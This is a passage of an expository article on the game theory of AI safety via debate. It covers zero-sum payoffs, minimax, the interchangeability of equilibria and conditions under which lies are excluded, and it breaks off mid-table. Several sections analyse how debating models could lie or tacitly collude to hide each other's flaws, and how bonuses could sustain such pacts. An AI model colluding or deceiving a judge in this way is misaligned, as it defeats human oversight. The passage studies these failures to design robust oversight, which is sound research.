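# Zero-sum payoffs and the honest equilibrium in two-player AI debate

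## The debate game and the game theory it uses

AI debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two systems answer the same question and argue over it in front of a judge, usually a person, and training rewards whichever system the judge prefers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They wanted a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. People can train a system by demonstrating a task, and they can often recognise a good performance of a task they cannot do themselves, such as a robot's backflip. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. Another system could point out those flaws, but its criticisms might also be flawed and need criticism in turn. In a debate, two opponents criticise each other's arguments until what remains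 in dispute is simple enough for a person to judge.

### The 2018 proposal

The basic version has two debaters and five rules.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. Each debater maximises its own probability of winning, so that whatever one gains the other loses.

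The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to favour the debater who said the most useful true thing. Nobody assigns sides or gives a debater the job of fooling the judge, and both debaters may defend the same answer if they think it is the best one to defend. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate, because the debate's purpose is to produce the training reward.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the rules with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no argument left that would change the judge's mind. Neither debater lists everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose,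 because she would be conceding that Bali beats Alaska. A debate therefore follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. The judge never sees the other branches and has to rely on each debater to have chosen the one most damaging to the opponent.

The method rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Their example of counting prime numbers shows why one might believe it. There are six primes from 1 to 16. If Alice claims there are seven, she must then say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to a false total, so at least one of them is false, and Bob points to it. If she claims three primes between 9 and 16, where there are two, she has to split that figure as well, and again one of the parts must be false. After four halvings the dispute has shrunk to a single number, perhaps 15, which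 Alice has to call prime, and the judge only needs to divide it by three. Doubling the range adds just one round, so a judge who can add and test one number can referee a count that would take far too long to carry out.

Irving and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that debate can settle any question in PSPACE if the judge makes no errors and the debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. Human judges do make errors, and a question about where to go on holiday can't be broken down into arithmetic. For debates in ordinary language, Irving and colleagues treat the central claim as something to test, and their own evidence in 2018 was a small experiment with images of handwritten digits.

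If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a term explained below), both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and that training would find something close to such an equilibrium. They have in mind training by self-play, in which copies of one model take both sides and each improves against an opponent that is improving too. Self-play had already produced very strong programs for Go and chess, but it is not guaranteed to converge in general. Irving and colleagues describe how it could fail in a debate. Both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies to expose, lose the skill of exposing them. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Amodei and Irving wrote that nothing guarantees that debate will arrive at optimal play or at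 correct statements.

### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

Whether the hope about equilibria makes sense depends on the payoffs, the numbers that each player tries to make as large as possible. If a win pays +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, a debater who wins with probability *p* and otherwise loses expects 2*p* − 1 and the opponent expects 1 − 2*p*, so the two expectations add up to zero. A game in which the payoffs always add up to zero is a zero-sum game. Rule 5 uses probabilities of winning, which add up to one, but this only changes the scale. *Game Theory Basics I*, a set of university lecture notes by Nachbar (2023), explains that multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change which choices are best for that player. Irving and colleagues also allow finer verdicts, in which the judge gives Alice any score *a* between −1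 and 1 and Bob receives −*a*.

They considered and rejected a softer rule that would reward both debaters whenever both argue honestly. The rule is appealing because training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous, but nobody can specify in advance what honesty means for a hard question. If both debaters can be rewarded, they could agree on a consistent but false story, and neither would have a reason to expose it.

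The table shows how the zero-sum rule affects such an agreement. Suppose each debater has spotted a flaw in the other's case. Each can engage with the flaw (E), exposing it to the judge, or gloss over it (G) and spend the time on a smoother argument. Each cell lists the first debater's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second debater: E | Second debater: G |
|---|---|---|
| **First debater: E** | 0, 0 | +0.2, −0.2 |
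| **First debater: G** | −0.2, +0.2 | 0, 0 |

A payoff of 0.2 means winning 60 per cent of the time, since 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. This judge moderately favours a debater who engages when the other does not, and is otherwise equally likely to pick either.

In game theory, a strategy is a plan for playing the game. E and G are pure strategies, and a mixed strategy chooses among pure strategies at random with fixed probabilities. Randomness helps in some games. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always makes the same choice loses to an opponent who notices, while a player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone. A debater using a mixed strategy might engage with flaws in seven debates out of ten, chosen at random.

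A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies. The term "equilibrium" refers to the strategies rather than their payoffs, and different equilibria can have the same payoffs or different ones.

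Irving and colleagues refer to Nash equilibria rather than "optimal play", the term one would use for chess, for two reasons. In some versions of debate, both sides move simultaneously, so neither sees the other's move before choosing its own. Even when they take turns, a model with limited capacity may play as if part of the position were hidden from it.

In the table, E is always the better choice. If the second debater engages, the first debater gets 0 from E and −0.2 from G. If the second debater glosses over the flaw, the first gets +0.2 from E and 0 from G. Mixing by the second debater does not alter this. When the second debater engages with probability *q*, the first expects

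- from E: 0 · *q* + 0.2 · (1 − *q*) = 0.2 − 0.2*q*
- from G: −0.2 · *q* + 0 · (1 − *q*) = −0.2*q*

and E is ahead by exactly 0.2 whatever *q* is. Any strategy that puts some weight on G therefore earns less than E does, and is never a best reply. The table looks the same from the second debater's side, so the second debater should engage too. That leaves (E, E) as the only equilibrium.

When each player makes the choice that is best for them individually, the result need not be good for the two together. In Nachbar's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both would benefit from an enforceable promise to cooperate. Such a promise would not help the debaters, because moving together from (E, E) to (G, G) leaves both at 0, and either could then gain 0.2 by going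 back to engaging. No change in a zero-sum game can make both players better off, so rewarding only the winner discourages a tacit agreement to ignore each other's flaws.

Real debates offer far more than two strategies, which makes it hard to ensure that an honest strategy is best against all of them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a set of debate rules that does so in theory. If the original claim is true, Alice wins by breaking it down honestly, whatever Bob does. If it is false, Bob wins with overwhelming probability by following the rules, whatever Alice does. An earlier set of rules, prover-estimator debate, guarantees only that Bob has some winning reply to each dishonest strategy Alice might commit to, and that reply can depend on her strategy in complicated ways. This is a guarantee about a Stackelberg equilibrium, the outcome when one player commits to a strategy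 first and the other replies to it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that training finds a strategy that is always best far more stably than it finds the right reply to each possible lie. The argument is plausible, because training against any opponent pushes a debater towards a choice like E in the table.

### When there is more than one equilibrium

In a coordination game, the players gain or lose together. For example, two players each pick left or right, and they receive a payoff only if their choices match.

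| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players pick left, each gets 2 and would drop to 0 by switching alone, so (left, left) is an equilibrium. If both pick right, each gets 1 and would also drop to 0 by switching alone, so (right, right) is an equilibrium too. In a third equilibrium, each player picks left with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of only 2/3. The strategies can't be swapped between equilibria. If one player picks left, as in the first equilibrium, and the other picks right, as in the second, both get 0.

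Nachbar describes a version with two suspects under questioning. If both stay silent, both go free; if both confess, both serve three years. Both outcomes are equilibria. A suspect who expects the other to confess does better by confessing too, because staying silent alone brings four years. Both would prefer the silent equilibrium, but neither can move them there alone.

A debate becomes a game of this sort if the judge rewards both sides for agreeing. Let left stand for telling the truth and right for telling one particular lie. Truth has the larger payoff in the table above only because that payoff was set to 2, and a lie that the judge finds more agreeable could just as easily have the larger one. In either case the debate has more than one equilibrium, so anyone who claims that equilibrium play is honest has to say which equilibrium they mean and explain why training would reach it.

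The 2018 paper rightly expresses its hope in terms of all Nash equilibria, but it does not work out what the zero-sum rule contributes. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, criticises Irving and colleagues for mentioning the zero-sum aspect only briefly and not formalising or analysing the game. This is fair about the payoffs, but a little harsh given that the paper includes a theorem about optimal play. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) is more explicit than the 2018 paper. It defines a debate as a two-player zero-sum game in which each side selects a strategy from its own set, and it counts the rules of a debate as successful only if, in every equilibrium, the answering system answers almost all questions correctly.

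Here, an equilibrium is honest if the debate returns the true answer, regardless of how the debaters argue for it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that debaters who bring about a correct verdict may still choose which true things to say and how to frame them. The zero-sum rule helps make "the honest equilibrium" well defined, because in a two-player zero-sum game each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, as Nash noted in 1950 while warning that this can fail in other games. Equal payoffs do not make the answer true, however. If the signs in the E/G table are flipped, so that the judge marks debaters down for engaging, the game is still zero-sum and still has a single equilibrium, which is (G, G). Whether a debate's equilibrium is honest therefore also depends on the judge and the arguments open to each side. Developers seldom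 have to reward only winning. They can also penalise a debater for drifting away from the model it started as, give partial credit, let the judge learn during training or add a third debater, and any of these may change the game enough that its equilibria no longer have equal payoffs.

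## Why every equilibrium of a zero-sum game pays the same

The claim that a zero-sum debate has only one equilibrium payoff rests on two theorems. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928, shows that every finite zero-sum game has a value, a payoff that both players can enforce. The second theorem shows that any two equilibria of a zero-sum game pay the same, and that the players can swap strategies between them. Its proof needs only four short inequalities and doesn't use the minimax theorem. If the game changes, one theorem may stop applying while the other still does. For instance, if the debaters can use only some strategies, the game may have no value, but the four inequalities still hold for any equilibria it has.

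### The value of a game

*John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) describes how von Neumann simplified a very broad idea of a game, which included roulette, chess and bridge. He defined a strategy as a complete plan that fixes a player's choice in every situation that could come up, so a game with many turns becomes one in which each player picks a single plan without knowing the other's. He also replaced chance events with their average effect on the payoffs. In debate, a plan covers a debater's answer to any question and its reply to anything the opponent might say. If the judge's verdicts are partly random, the payoff is the average over those verdicts. A debate with a limit on its length has finitely many plans, though far too many to list.

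A small example shows what the theorem adds. The first debater has two arguments for its answer, A and B, but time to make only one. The second debater must prepare a rebuttal to one of them before hearing which one the first debater makes. Either argument wins if the second debater hasn't prepared a rebuttal to it. If the second debater has, A loses but B still draws. The table lists the first debater's payoff, and the second debater's payoff is its negative.

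| | Second rebuts A | Second rebuts B |
|---|---|---|
| **First argues A** | −1 | +1 |
| **First argues B** | +1 | 0 |

If the first debater had to announce its argument in advance, the second would prepare for it, so the first would announce B and get a draw, for a payoff of 0. If the second debater had to announce its rebuttal in advance, the first would make the other argument and win, for a payoff of +1. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because in every cell one debater would do better by switching.

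Mixed strategies close the gap. Suppose the first debater argues A with probability *p*. Its expected payoff is 1 − 2*p* if the second debater rebuts A, and *p* if the second rebuts B. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at *p* = 1/3, where both are 1/3. The first debater then expects 1/3 whatever the second does, even if it reveals *p*, as long as the actual draw stays secret. If the second debater rebuts A with probability 1/3, both arguments earn the first debater exactly 1/3. The first debater can therefore guarantee an expected payoff of 1/3, and the second can prevent it from expecting more, so 1/3 is the value of the game.

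Write *u*(*x*, *y*) for the first debater's expected payoff when the first plays the mixed strategy *x* and the second plays *y*. The second debater wants this number to be small. The minimax theorem states that in every finite game

max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*).

On the left, the first debater commits to a mixed strategy and the second replies with the best counter to it. On the right, the second debater commits first. The left side can never exceed the right, because a player can't gain by showing their plan to an opponent with opposite interests. Von Neumann proved that with mixed strategies they don't lose by it either, so the two sides are equal. Their common value is *v*, and a strategy that guarantees it is optimal. Therefore, in a zero-sum game, a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player commits first, has the same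 payoff as a Nash equilibrium. This means that proving a guarantee for Stackelberg equilibria, as is done for prover-estimator debate, doesn't lower the payoff.

Kjeldsen mentions a common criticism that the solution is too defensive because it describes the best a player can do in the worst case. Against a second debater who always rebuts A, arguing B every time would earn +1, while the optimal mixture still earns only 1/3. This caution mostly suits debate, because the method relies on opponents that find the most damaging reply, which is the worst case.

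### Two ways to prove it

The shortest proof of the minimax theorem uses linear programming. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The first debater looks for probabilities *x* and the largest number *g* such that *x* earns at least *g* against each pure strategy of the second debater. The second debater looks for probabilities *y* and the smallest number *h* such that no pure strategy of the first earns more than *h* against *y*. Any values that meet these constraints satisfy *g* ≤ *u*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *h*. The two programs are duals, with each variable in one corresponding to a constraint in the other. The strong duality theorem therefore implies that the largest *g* equals the smallest *h*, which is the minimax theorem.

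Minimax also nearly implies strong duality. According to *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs* (2023), Dantzig proved an "almost equivalence" between the two theorems, and von Stengel later gave another proof that minimax implies strong duality. Kjeldsen finds no system of linear inequalities in the original 1928 proof and argues that von Neumann recognised the connection only gradually over the following years. Computers can solve linear programs quickly, so they can quickly find an equilibrium of a zero-sum game if its payoff table is small enough to write down. Cai, Candogan and colleagues point out in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* that finding an equilibrium is hard for two-player games in general.

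A second proof uses learning, which makes it more relevant to training. Suppose that two debaters play the same game many times, adjusting their strategies as they go. A debater's regret is how much more it would have earned per round by always playing the single strategy that was best in hindsight. Some learning rules push regret towards zero whatever the opponent does. Let both debaters use such rules, and let *m* be the first debater's average payoff so far, *x̄* and *ȳ* the first and second debaters' average strategies, and *r* and *s* their respective regrets.

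- No strategy earns the first debater more than *m* + *r* against *ȳ*, because otherwise its regret would be larger than *r*.
- No strategy of the second debater holds *x̄* below *m* − *s*, for the same reason.

If the second debater commits to *ȳ*, the first gets at most *m* + *r*. If the first debater commits to *x̄*, the first gets at least *m* − *s*. The two sides of von Neumann's equation therefore differ by at most *r* + *s*. Their difference is a fixed number, and the regrets *r* and *s* shrink towards zero, so the two sides must be equal.

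The proof also shows that the average strategies get ever closer to optimal, which Cai and colleagues mention as a way for players to reach an equilibrium without solving a linear program. The latest strategies need not do the same. In rock-paper-scissors, two learners can keep cycling through the moves forever while their average strategies settle at a third for each move. The result therefore gives no guarantee to a developer who keeps only the last version of a debater. Choosing at random among all the versions saved during training would give one, but only if the training method has low regret, which is not guaranteed in general for reinforcement learning on a large language model.

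### One payoff for every equilibrium

Let (*x*, *y*) and (*x′*, *y′*) be any two equilibria of a zero-sum game. The four inequalities compare the first debater's payoff in these equilibria with its payoff in the pairs (*x*, *y′*) and (*x′*, *y*).

1. *u*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *u*(*x′*, *y*). The strategy *x* is a best reply to *y*, so the first debater would not gain by playing *x′* instead.
2. *u*(*x′*, *y*) ≥ *u*(*x′*, *y′*). The strategy *y′* is a best reply to *x′*, so no other strategy of the second debater holds the first to a lower payoff.
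3. *u*(*x′*, *y′*) ≥ *u*(*x*, *y′*). The strategy *x′* is a best reply to *y′*.
4. *u*(*x*, *y′*) ≥ *u*(*x*, *y*). The strategy *y* is a best reply to *x*.

The payoffs never rise along the chain, which begins and ends with *u*(*x*, *y*), so all four are equal. Steps 2 and 4 rely on the zero-sum rule, under which the second debater's best reply is also the one that minimizes the first debater's payoff. Those two steps fail in a general-sum game.

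Because the payoffs are equal, swapping strategies between the two equilibria also gives equilibria. The first debater can get at most *u*(*x′*, *y′*) against *y′*, and *x* achieves that, so *x* is a best reply to *y′*. The second debater cannot push the first's payoff below *u*(*x*, *y*) against *x*, and *y′* holds it to that, so *y′* is a best reply to *x*. Therefore (*x*, *y′*) is an equilibrium, and the same argument works for (*x′*, *y*).

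In 1950 Nash had remarked only on the equal payoffs. A year later, in *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) named the swapping property the "interchangeability condition". He called a game solvable if its equilibria meet this condition, and stated that "a two-person zero-sum game is always solvable". One of his examples of an unsolvable game shows why equal payoffs alone don't make equilibria interchangeable. Two players get 1 each if their choices match and lose 10 each if they don't. Both ways of matching are equilibria with the same payoffs, but if the players follow different ones, each loses 10. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random and get −4.5 each on average.

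The strategies that appear in equilibria of a zero-sum game are exactly the optimal ones. At an equilibrium (*x*, *y*), the second debater can't push the payoff below *u*(*x*, *y*), so *x* guarantees at least that amount. The first debater can't push it higher, so *y* limits the payoff to that amount. The two bounds are equal, so *u*(*x*, *y*) is the game's value, *v*. Conversely, if *x* guarantees at least *v* and *y* holds the payoff to at most *v*, then together they produce exactly *v*, and neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone. This is why Nash could write in 1950 that the minimax theorem and the existence of an equilibrium are equivalent for two-person zero-sum games. His own existence proof therefore gives a third proof of von Neumann's theorem.

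Suppose two companies each train a pair of debaters on the same game, from different starting points. If each pair reaches an equilibrium, the first debater from one pair and the second debater from the other are also in equilibrium, with the same payoff. The companies don't need to coordinate on which equilibrium to use. In a game like Nash's matching example, by contrast, the two companies' models might each play an equilibrium strategy and still do badly together. The theorem covers only payoffs, so the debates themselves may be quite different. For example, one model may rely on statistics and another on historical cases.

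A good result against one strong opponent is weak evidence that a debater is hard to exploit. In the game with arguments A and B, the first debater scores exactly 1/3 against an optimal second debater, whichever argument the first makes. A first debater that always argues A therefore does as well against that opponent as an optimal one would, but it loses every debate to an opponent that always rebuts A. Nash called games without this problem strongly solvable, and noted that zero-sum games generally are not unless they have an equilibrium in pure strategies. Training a new opponent specifically to beat the debater is a better test.

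### When play or payoffs are slightly off

No training run finds an exact equilibrium. Suppose that neither debater can gain more than *e* by changing its strategy alone. The first debater would get at least *v* by switching to an optimal strategy, and the switch would gain it at most *e*, so it must already be getting at least *v* − *e*. The same reasoning for the second debater shows that the first gets at most *v* + *e*. So at an approximate equilibrium with slack *e*, the first debater's payoff is within *e* of the value *v*.

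The strategies are a little worse than the payoff suggests. The second debater could still lower the payoff by up to *e*, so *x* only guarantees at least *v* − 2*e*. Likewise, *y* concedes at most *v* + 2*e*. Swapping strategies between two such pairs therefore produces another approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater can gain more than 4*e* by deviating, so interchangeability weakens gradually as *e* grows. In practice, a developer can train a fresh opponent against a frozen debater and measure how much it gains, but this only puts a lower limit on *e*, since a better opponent might exist.

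The payoffs may be slightly off as well. Let *z* be the first debater's payoff in some zero-sum game, and suppose that the rewards actually used in training, *u*₁ and *u*₂, differ from *z* and −*z* by at most *d* in every cell of the table. Take any equilibrium (*x*, *y*) of the actual game and any alternative *x″* for the first debater. Then

*z*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *u*₁(*x*, *y*) − *d* ≥ *u*₁(*x″*, *y*) − *d* ≥ *z*(*x″*, *y*) − 2*d*.

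The first and last steps use the limit on the difference, and the middle step holds because *x* is a best reply in the actual game. So in the zero-sum game, neither debater could gain more than 2*d* by changing strategy. Every equilibrium of the actual game is therefore an approximate equilibrium of the zero-sum game with slack 2*d*, and its zero-sum payoff lies within 2*d* of the value *v*. The first debater's actual reward lies between *v* − *d* and *v* + 3*d*.

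Suppose a developer adds bonuses and penalties of at most 0.05 to a game in which a win pays +1 and a loss −1. The new game may have several equilibria with different rewards, but the rewards can't be far apart. At every equilibrium, the payoff without the bonuses and penalties is within 0.1 of the original game's value. If there are no draws, that is a difference of at most five percentage points in the chance of winning.

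The bound limits payoffs but not behaviour. If a debater has two optimal strategies, one that quotes evidence and one that relies on analogies, a bonus of 0.001 for analogies can make it stop quoting evidence. A small change in reward is therefore safe only if every near-optimal strategy is acceptable.

### Repeated debates and shared signals

The same two models may debate thousands of times, and in many games repetition creates new equilibria. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, players who expect to meet again can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish defection. Two debaters might seem able to do the same by agreeing not to expose each other's mistakes.

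Zero-sum payoffs rule this out. Suppose both debaters add up their payoffs over all the debates, using the same weights as each other. The first debater can guarantee an average of *v* by playing an optimal strategy afresh in every debate, regardless of what happened before. The second debater can hold the first to *v* in the same way. Every equilibrium of the repeated game therefore gives the first debater an average payoff of *v* per debate, and threats and promises cannot change it.

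A subtler worry is that two copies of one model may coordinate without communicating, because both respond to the same cue, such as a phrase in the question. Game theorists describe such play with a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint probability distribution over pairs of strategies in which neither player would gain by committing to one fixed strategy before seeing the cue, while the other kept following it. In a two-player zero-sum game, even the equilibria in this broad class all give the first player the same payoff. To prove this, let *c* be the first debater's payoff under the joint distribution, and let *x̄* and *ȳ* be the two debaters' average strategies.

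- The first debater gains nothing by ignoring the signal, so *c* is at least as large as the best payoff available against *ȳ*, and that is at least *v*.
- The second debater gains nothing either, so *c* is no larger than the worst payoff that *x̄* can get, and that is at most *v*.

So *c* = *v*, playing *x̄* guarantees at least *v*, and playing *ȳ* concedes at most *v*. Each debater's average strategy is therefore optimal, which Cai and colleagues list among the strong properties of two-person zero-sum games.

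Individual rounds can still look odd. Suppose a shared signal tells both players of rock-paper-scissors to choose rock, or both paper, or both scissors, with a chance of one third each. Every round is a tie, so each player gets 0. A player who ignores the signal and always chooses the same move also earns 0 on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It looks like collusion, since a player who heard "rock" could win by switching to paper. But neither player profits from it, and each one's choices, taken alone, are the optimal mixture. This is only partly reassuring for debate. Coordination can't change the payoffs, but the record of two debaters playing each other may be misleading, so the developer should judge each debater by how it does against outsiders.

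### Payoff changes that leave the best replies alone

Developers rarely use payoffs of just +1 and −1. Three kinds of change to the payoffs leave every best reply, and therefore every equilibrium, unchanged. Each proof compares two strategies of the first debater, *x* and *x″*, against the same opponent strategy *y*.

- **Adding a constant *k*.** The difference (*u*(*x*, *y*) + *k*) − (*u*(*x″*, *y*) + *k*) is still *u*(*x*, *y*) − *u*(*x″*, *y*), because the constant cancels.
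- **Multiplying by a positive number *a*.** The difference becomes *a* times what it was. It keeps its sign, so the better strategy is still better.
- **Adding a term *t*(*y*) that depends only on the opponent's strategy.** Both payoffs grow by the same *t*(*y*), which cancels like a constant. The first debater has no control over *y*.

We can change the second debater's payoffs in the same ways, and the two debaters' multipliers can differ. These changes don't include adding a penalty that depends on a debater's own strategy, such as a KL penalty, because that can change which strategy is best.

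The third change needs more care than the other two. It preserves the equilibria, and strategies can still be swapped between them, but the payoffs can now differ. If the second debater has two optimal strategies, and the first debater gets a bonus of 0.1 whenever the second uses a particular one of them, then the first debater's reward differs between equilibria by up to 0.1.

A bonus that depends on the opponent's move can also undo the protection against pacts. Suppose that, in the earlier game where each debater either engages with the other's flaws or glosses over them, and engaging alone earns 0.2, each debater also gets 0.5 whenever its opponent glosses over the flaws. In a single debate, engaging is still the best choice for both. But if both gloss over, each now gets 0.5 instead of 0, so the game has become a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose also that the two debaters keep meeting with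 no known last round, and each threatens to engage for ever after if the other does so once. A debater that breaks the pact gets 0.7 in that round and 0 afterwards, while one that keeps it gets 0.5 in every round. The pact therefore holds as long as the chance of another debate is at least 2 in 7. In repeated play, the bonus could reward debaters for staying silent about each other's flaws, which debate is meant to prevent.

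*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) shows that, among rules that replace each player's payoff in each cell by some function of that payoff, only combinations of the three changes above preserve the equilibria in every game. Keeping the order of the outcomes isn't enough. In the game with arguments A and B, suppose the first debater now gets 0.5 for a draw, while the second still gets 0. Both debaters rank the outcomes as before, but the first is now indifferent between A and B only if the second rebuts A with probability 1/5 instead of 1/3.

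The same example settles a question about what "opposed interests" means. Game theorists call a game strictly competitive if, whenever the players switch from one pair of mixed strategies to another, either both payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls. Writers had long asserted that such games are zero-sum games with rescaled payoffs. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, found no proof in the literature and supplied two. One proof starts with two tables, the first player's gains and the second player's losses, each rescaled so that its largest entry is 1 and its smallest is 0. Because the game is strictly competitive, the largest entries are in the same cells of both tables, and so are the smallest. If the rescaled tables differed, there would be a cell where they differed most. Some pair of mixed strategies that puts weight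 on a largest cell and a smallest cell would give the first player exactly the gain in that cell, so by strict competition it would also give the second player exactly the loss in that cell. The difference between the tables under those strategies would then equal the biggest difference in any cell. But it is an average that includes a cell with no difference, so it has to be smaller. The tables must therefore be identical.

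This result depends on mixed strategies. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, warn that a game can be adversarial in its pure outcomes but stop being so once players randomise. With the altered draw, for example, the two debaters have exactly opposite preferences over pure outcomes. But if the first argues A and the second rebuts it with probability 3/8, the first expects 0.25 and the second −0.25, and both would prefer the draw, which gives them 0.5 and 0. The paper also extends the theorem to infinitely many strategies, provided that players can mix and that payoffs are averaged over the mixture.

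A game can fail this strict test and still have the same best replies as a zero-sum game. Moulin and Vial (1978) introduced a class of games based on this property in *Strategically zero-sum games*. A game has the property if there are positive weights *a* and *b* such that *a*·*u*₁ + *b*·*u*₂ = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), where *f*(*x*) depends only on the first debater's strategy and *g*(*y*) only on the second's. To see why, let *z* = *a*·*u*₁ − *g*(*y*). The first debater can't affect *g*(*y*), so their best replies are the same under *z* as under *u*₁. Rearranging gives *b*·*u*₂ = *f*(*x*) − *z*, and the second debater can't affect *f*(*x*), so their best replies are the same under −*z* as under *u*₂. The zero-sum game with payoffs *z* and −*z* therefore has the same best replies as the original.

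The game with the altered draw meets the condition. With weights 6 and 5, the four sums are −1 and 1 if the first debater argues A, and 1 and 3 if it argues B. Arguing B instead of A adds 2 to the sum whatever the second debater does, so the sum splits as required. The coordination game in which players get 2 each if both choose left and 1 each if both choose right fails the condition, because choosing left instead of right raises the weighted sum if the other player chooses left and lowers it if the other chooses right, whatever the weights.

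An equilibrium is completely mixed if both players use every one of their pure strategies with some probability. Moulin and Vial also showed that in a game equivalent to a zero-sum game, no correlation scheme of the broad kind they studied, which includes shared signals, can improve on such an equilibrium. Any other game with completely mixed equilibria has at least one that such a scheme can improve on.

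## From one value to an honest equilibrium

A debater gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of a zero-sum debate, but you can't tell from the payoff which answer the debater defended. Suppose the judge can't tell a certain lie from the truth, so a debater who tells the lie can always force a draw, and suppose that neither side can guarantee more than a draw. The value is then 0, and lying and honesty both guarantee it. Any two optimal strategies form an equilibrium, so both debaters telling the truth is one equilibrium and both telling the lie is another, each with a payoff of 0.

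### The condition that excludes a wrong answer

A wrong answer appears in no equilibrium strategy if and only if the opponent has an optimal strategy against which every pure strategy defending that answer earns strictly less than the value of the game.

The "if" half takes a few lines. Let *v* be the value to the debater and *x\** an optimal strategy of the opponent, so that no plan earns the debater more than *v* against *x\**. Suppose that plans defending the wrong answer earn at most *v* − *m* against *x\**, where *m* is positive. In some equilibrium, let the debater defend the wrong answer with probability *q*. Equilibrium strategies are optimal, so the debater earns at least *v* against *x\**. But it also earns at most

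*q*(*v* − *m*) + (1 − *q*)*v* = *v* − *qm*,

and both can hold only if *q* = 0.

The number *m* is the honesty margin. The larger it is, the less dishonesty can survive imperfect training. At an approximate equilibrium with slack *e*, the debater's strategy still guarantees at least *v* − 2*e*, so *q*, the probability that the debater defends the wrong answer, can be at most 2*e*/*m*. If *e* is 0.02, that limit is 8 per cent with a margin of 0.5 and 80 per cent with a margin of 0.05.

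The "only if" half is the claim that if no optimal opponent strategy holds a plan below the value, some optimal debater strategy uses that plan. Raghavan (1994), in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, calls this the equalizer theorem. To prove it, we subtract *v* from every payoff, so that the value becomes 0. We then ask whether there are non-negative weights on the debater's plans, with a weight of exactly 1 on the plan in question, whose combined payoff is at least 0 against every opponent plan. If such weights exist, dividing them by their sum gives an optimal strategy that uses the plan. If they don't, a standard result about separating a point from a convex set gives non-negative weights on the opponent's plans instead. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are a strategy that holds all the debater's plans to 0 or less and the plan in question to strictly less than 0. So for every plan, either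 the debater has an optimal strategy that uses it or the opponent has an optimal strategy that holds it below the value, but never both.

A debater can defend the same wrong answer in many ways, and different optimal strategies for the opponent may make different defenses earn less than the value of the game. If the opponent chooses at random among these strategies, the mixture is still optimal, and every dishonest plan earns less than the value against it. If there are finitely many such plans, each falls short by at least some fixed positive margin.

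Hoffman and Millham (1968), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Uniqueness of Optimal Strategies*, call a plan essential if at least one optimal strategy uses it, so the condition determines when a lie is inessential. In linear programming, this fact is called strict complementarity. A plan's probability is a variable in one program, and the amount by which the opponent holds that plan's payoff below the value is the slack in the matching constraint of the other. Complementary slackness means that at least one of these two quantities is zero in every pair of optimal solutions, and strict complementarity means that some optimal pair has exactly one of them zero for every plan. Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, notes that Luce and Raiffa stated a version of this for games without proof, and suggests that they may have forgotten to cite a corollary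 in Goldman and Tucker's *Theory of Linear Programming* (1956).

### Why a refutation for every lie is not enough

A lie can survive in equilibrium even if some argument defeats it. To rule out the lie, that argument must also belong to an optimal strategy, and it may not if using it lowers a debater's payoff against an honest opponent.

Suppose each debater picks one of three plans before hearing from the other. Under plan H, the debater gives the true answer and argues for it. Under plan L, the debater lies. Under plan C, the debater gives the true answer but spends part of the debate on checks that would expose a lie. C beats L every time. Against H the checks are wasted, and C loses by 0.2 on average. H leaves no time for checks, so it only draws with L. The table lists the first debater's payoff.

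| | Second: H | Second: L | Second: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First: H** | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| **First: L** | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **First: C** | −0.2 | +1 | 0 |

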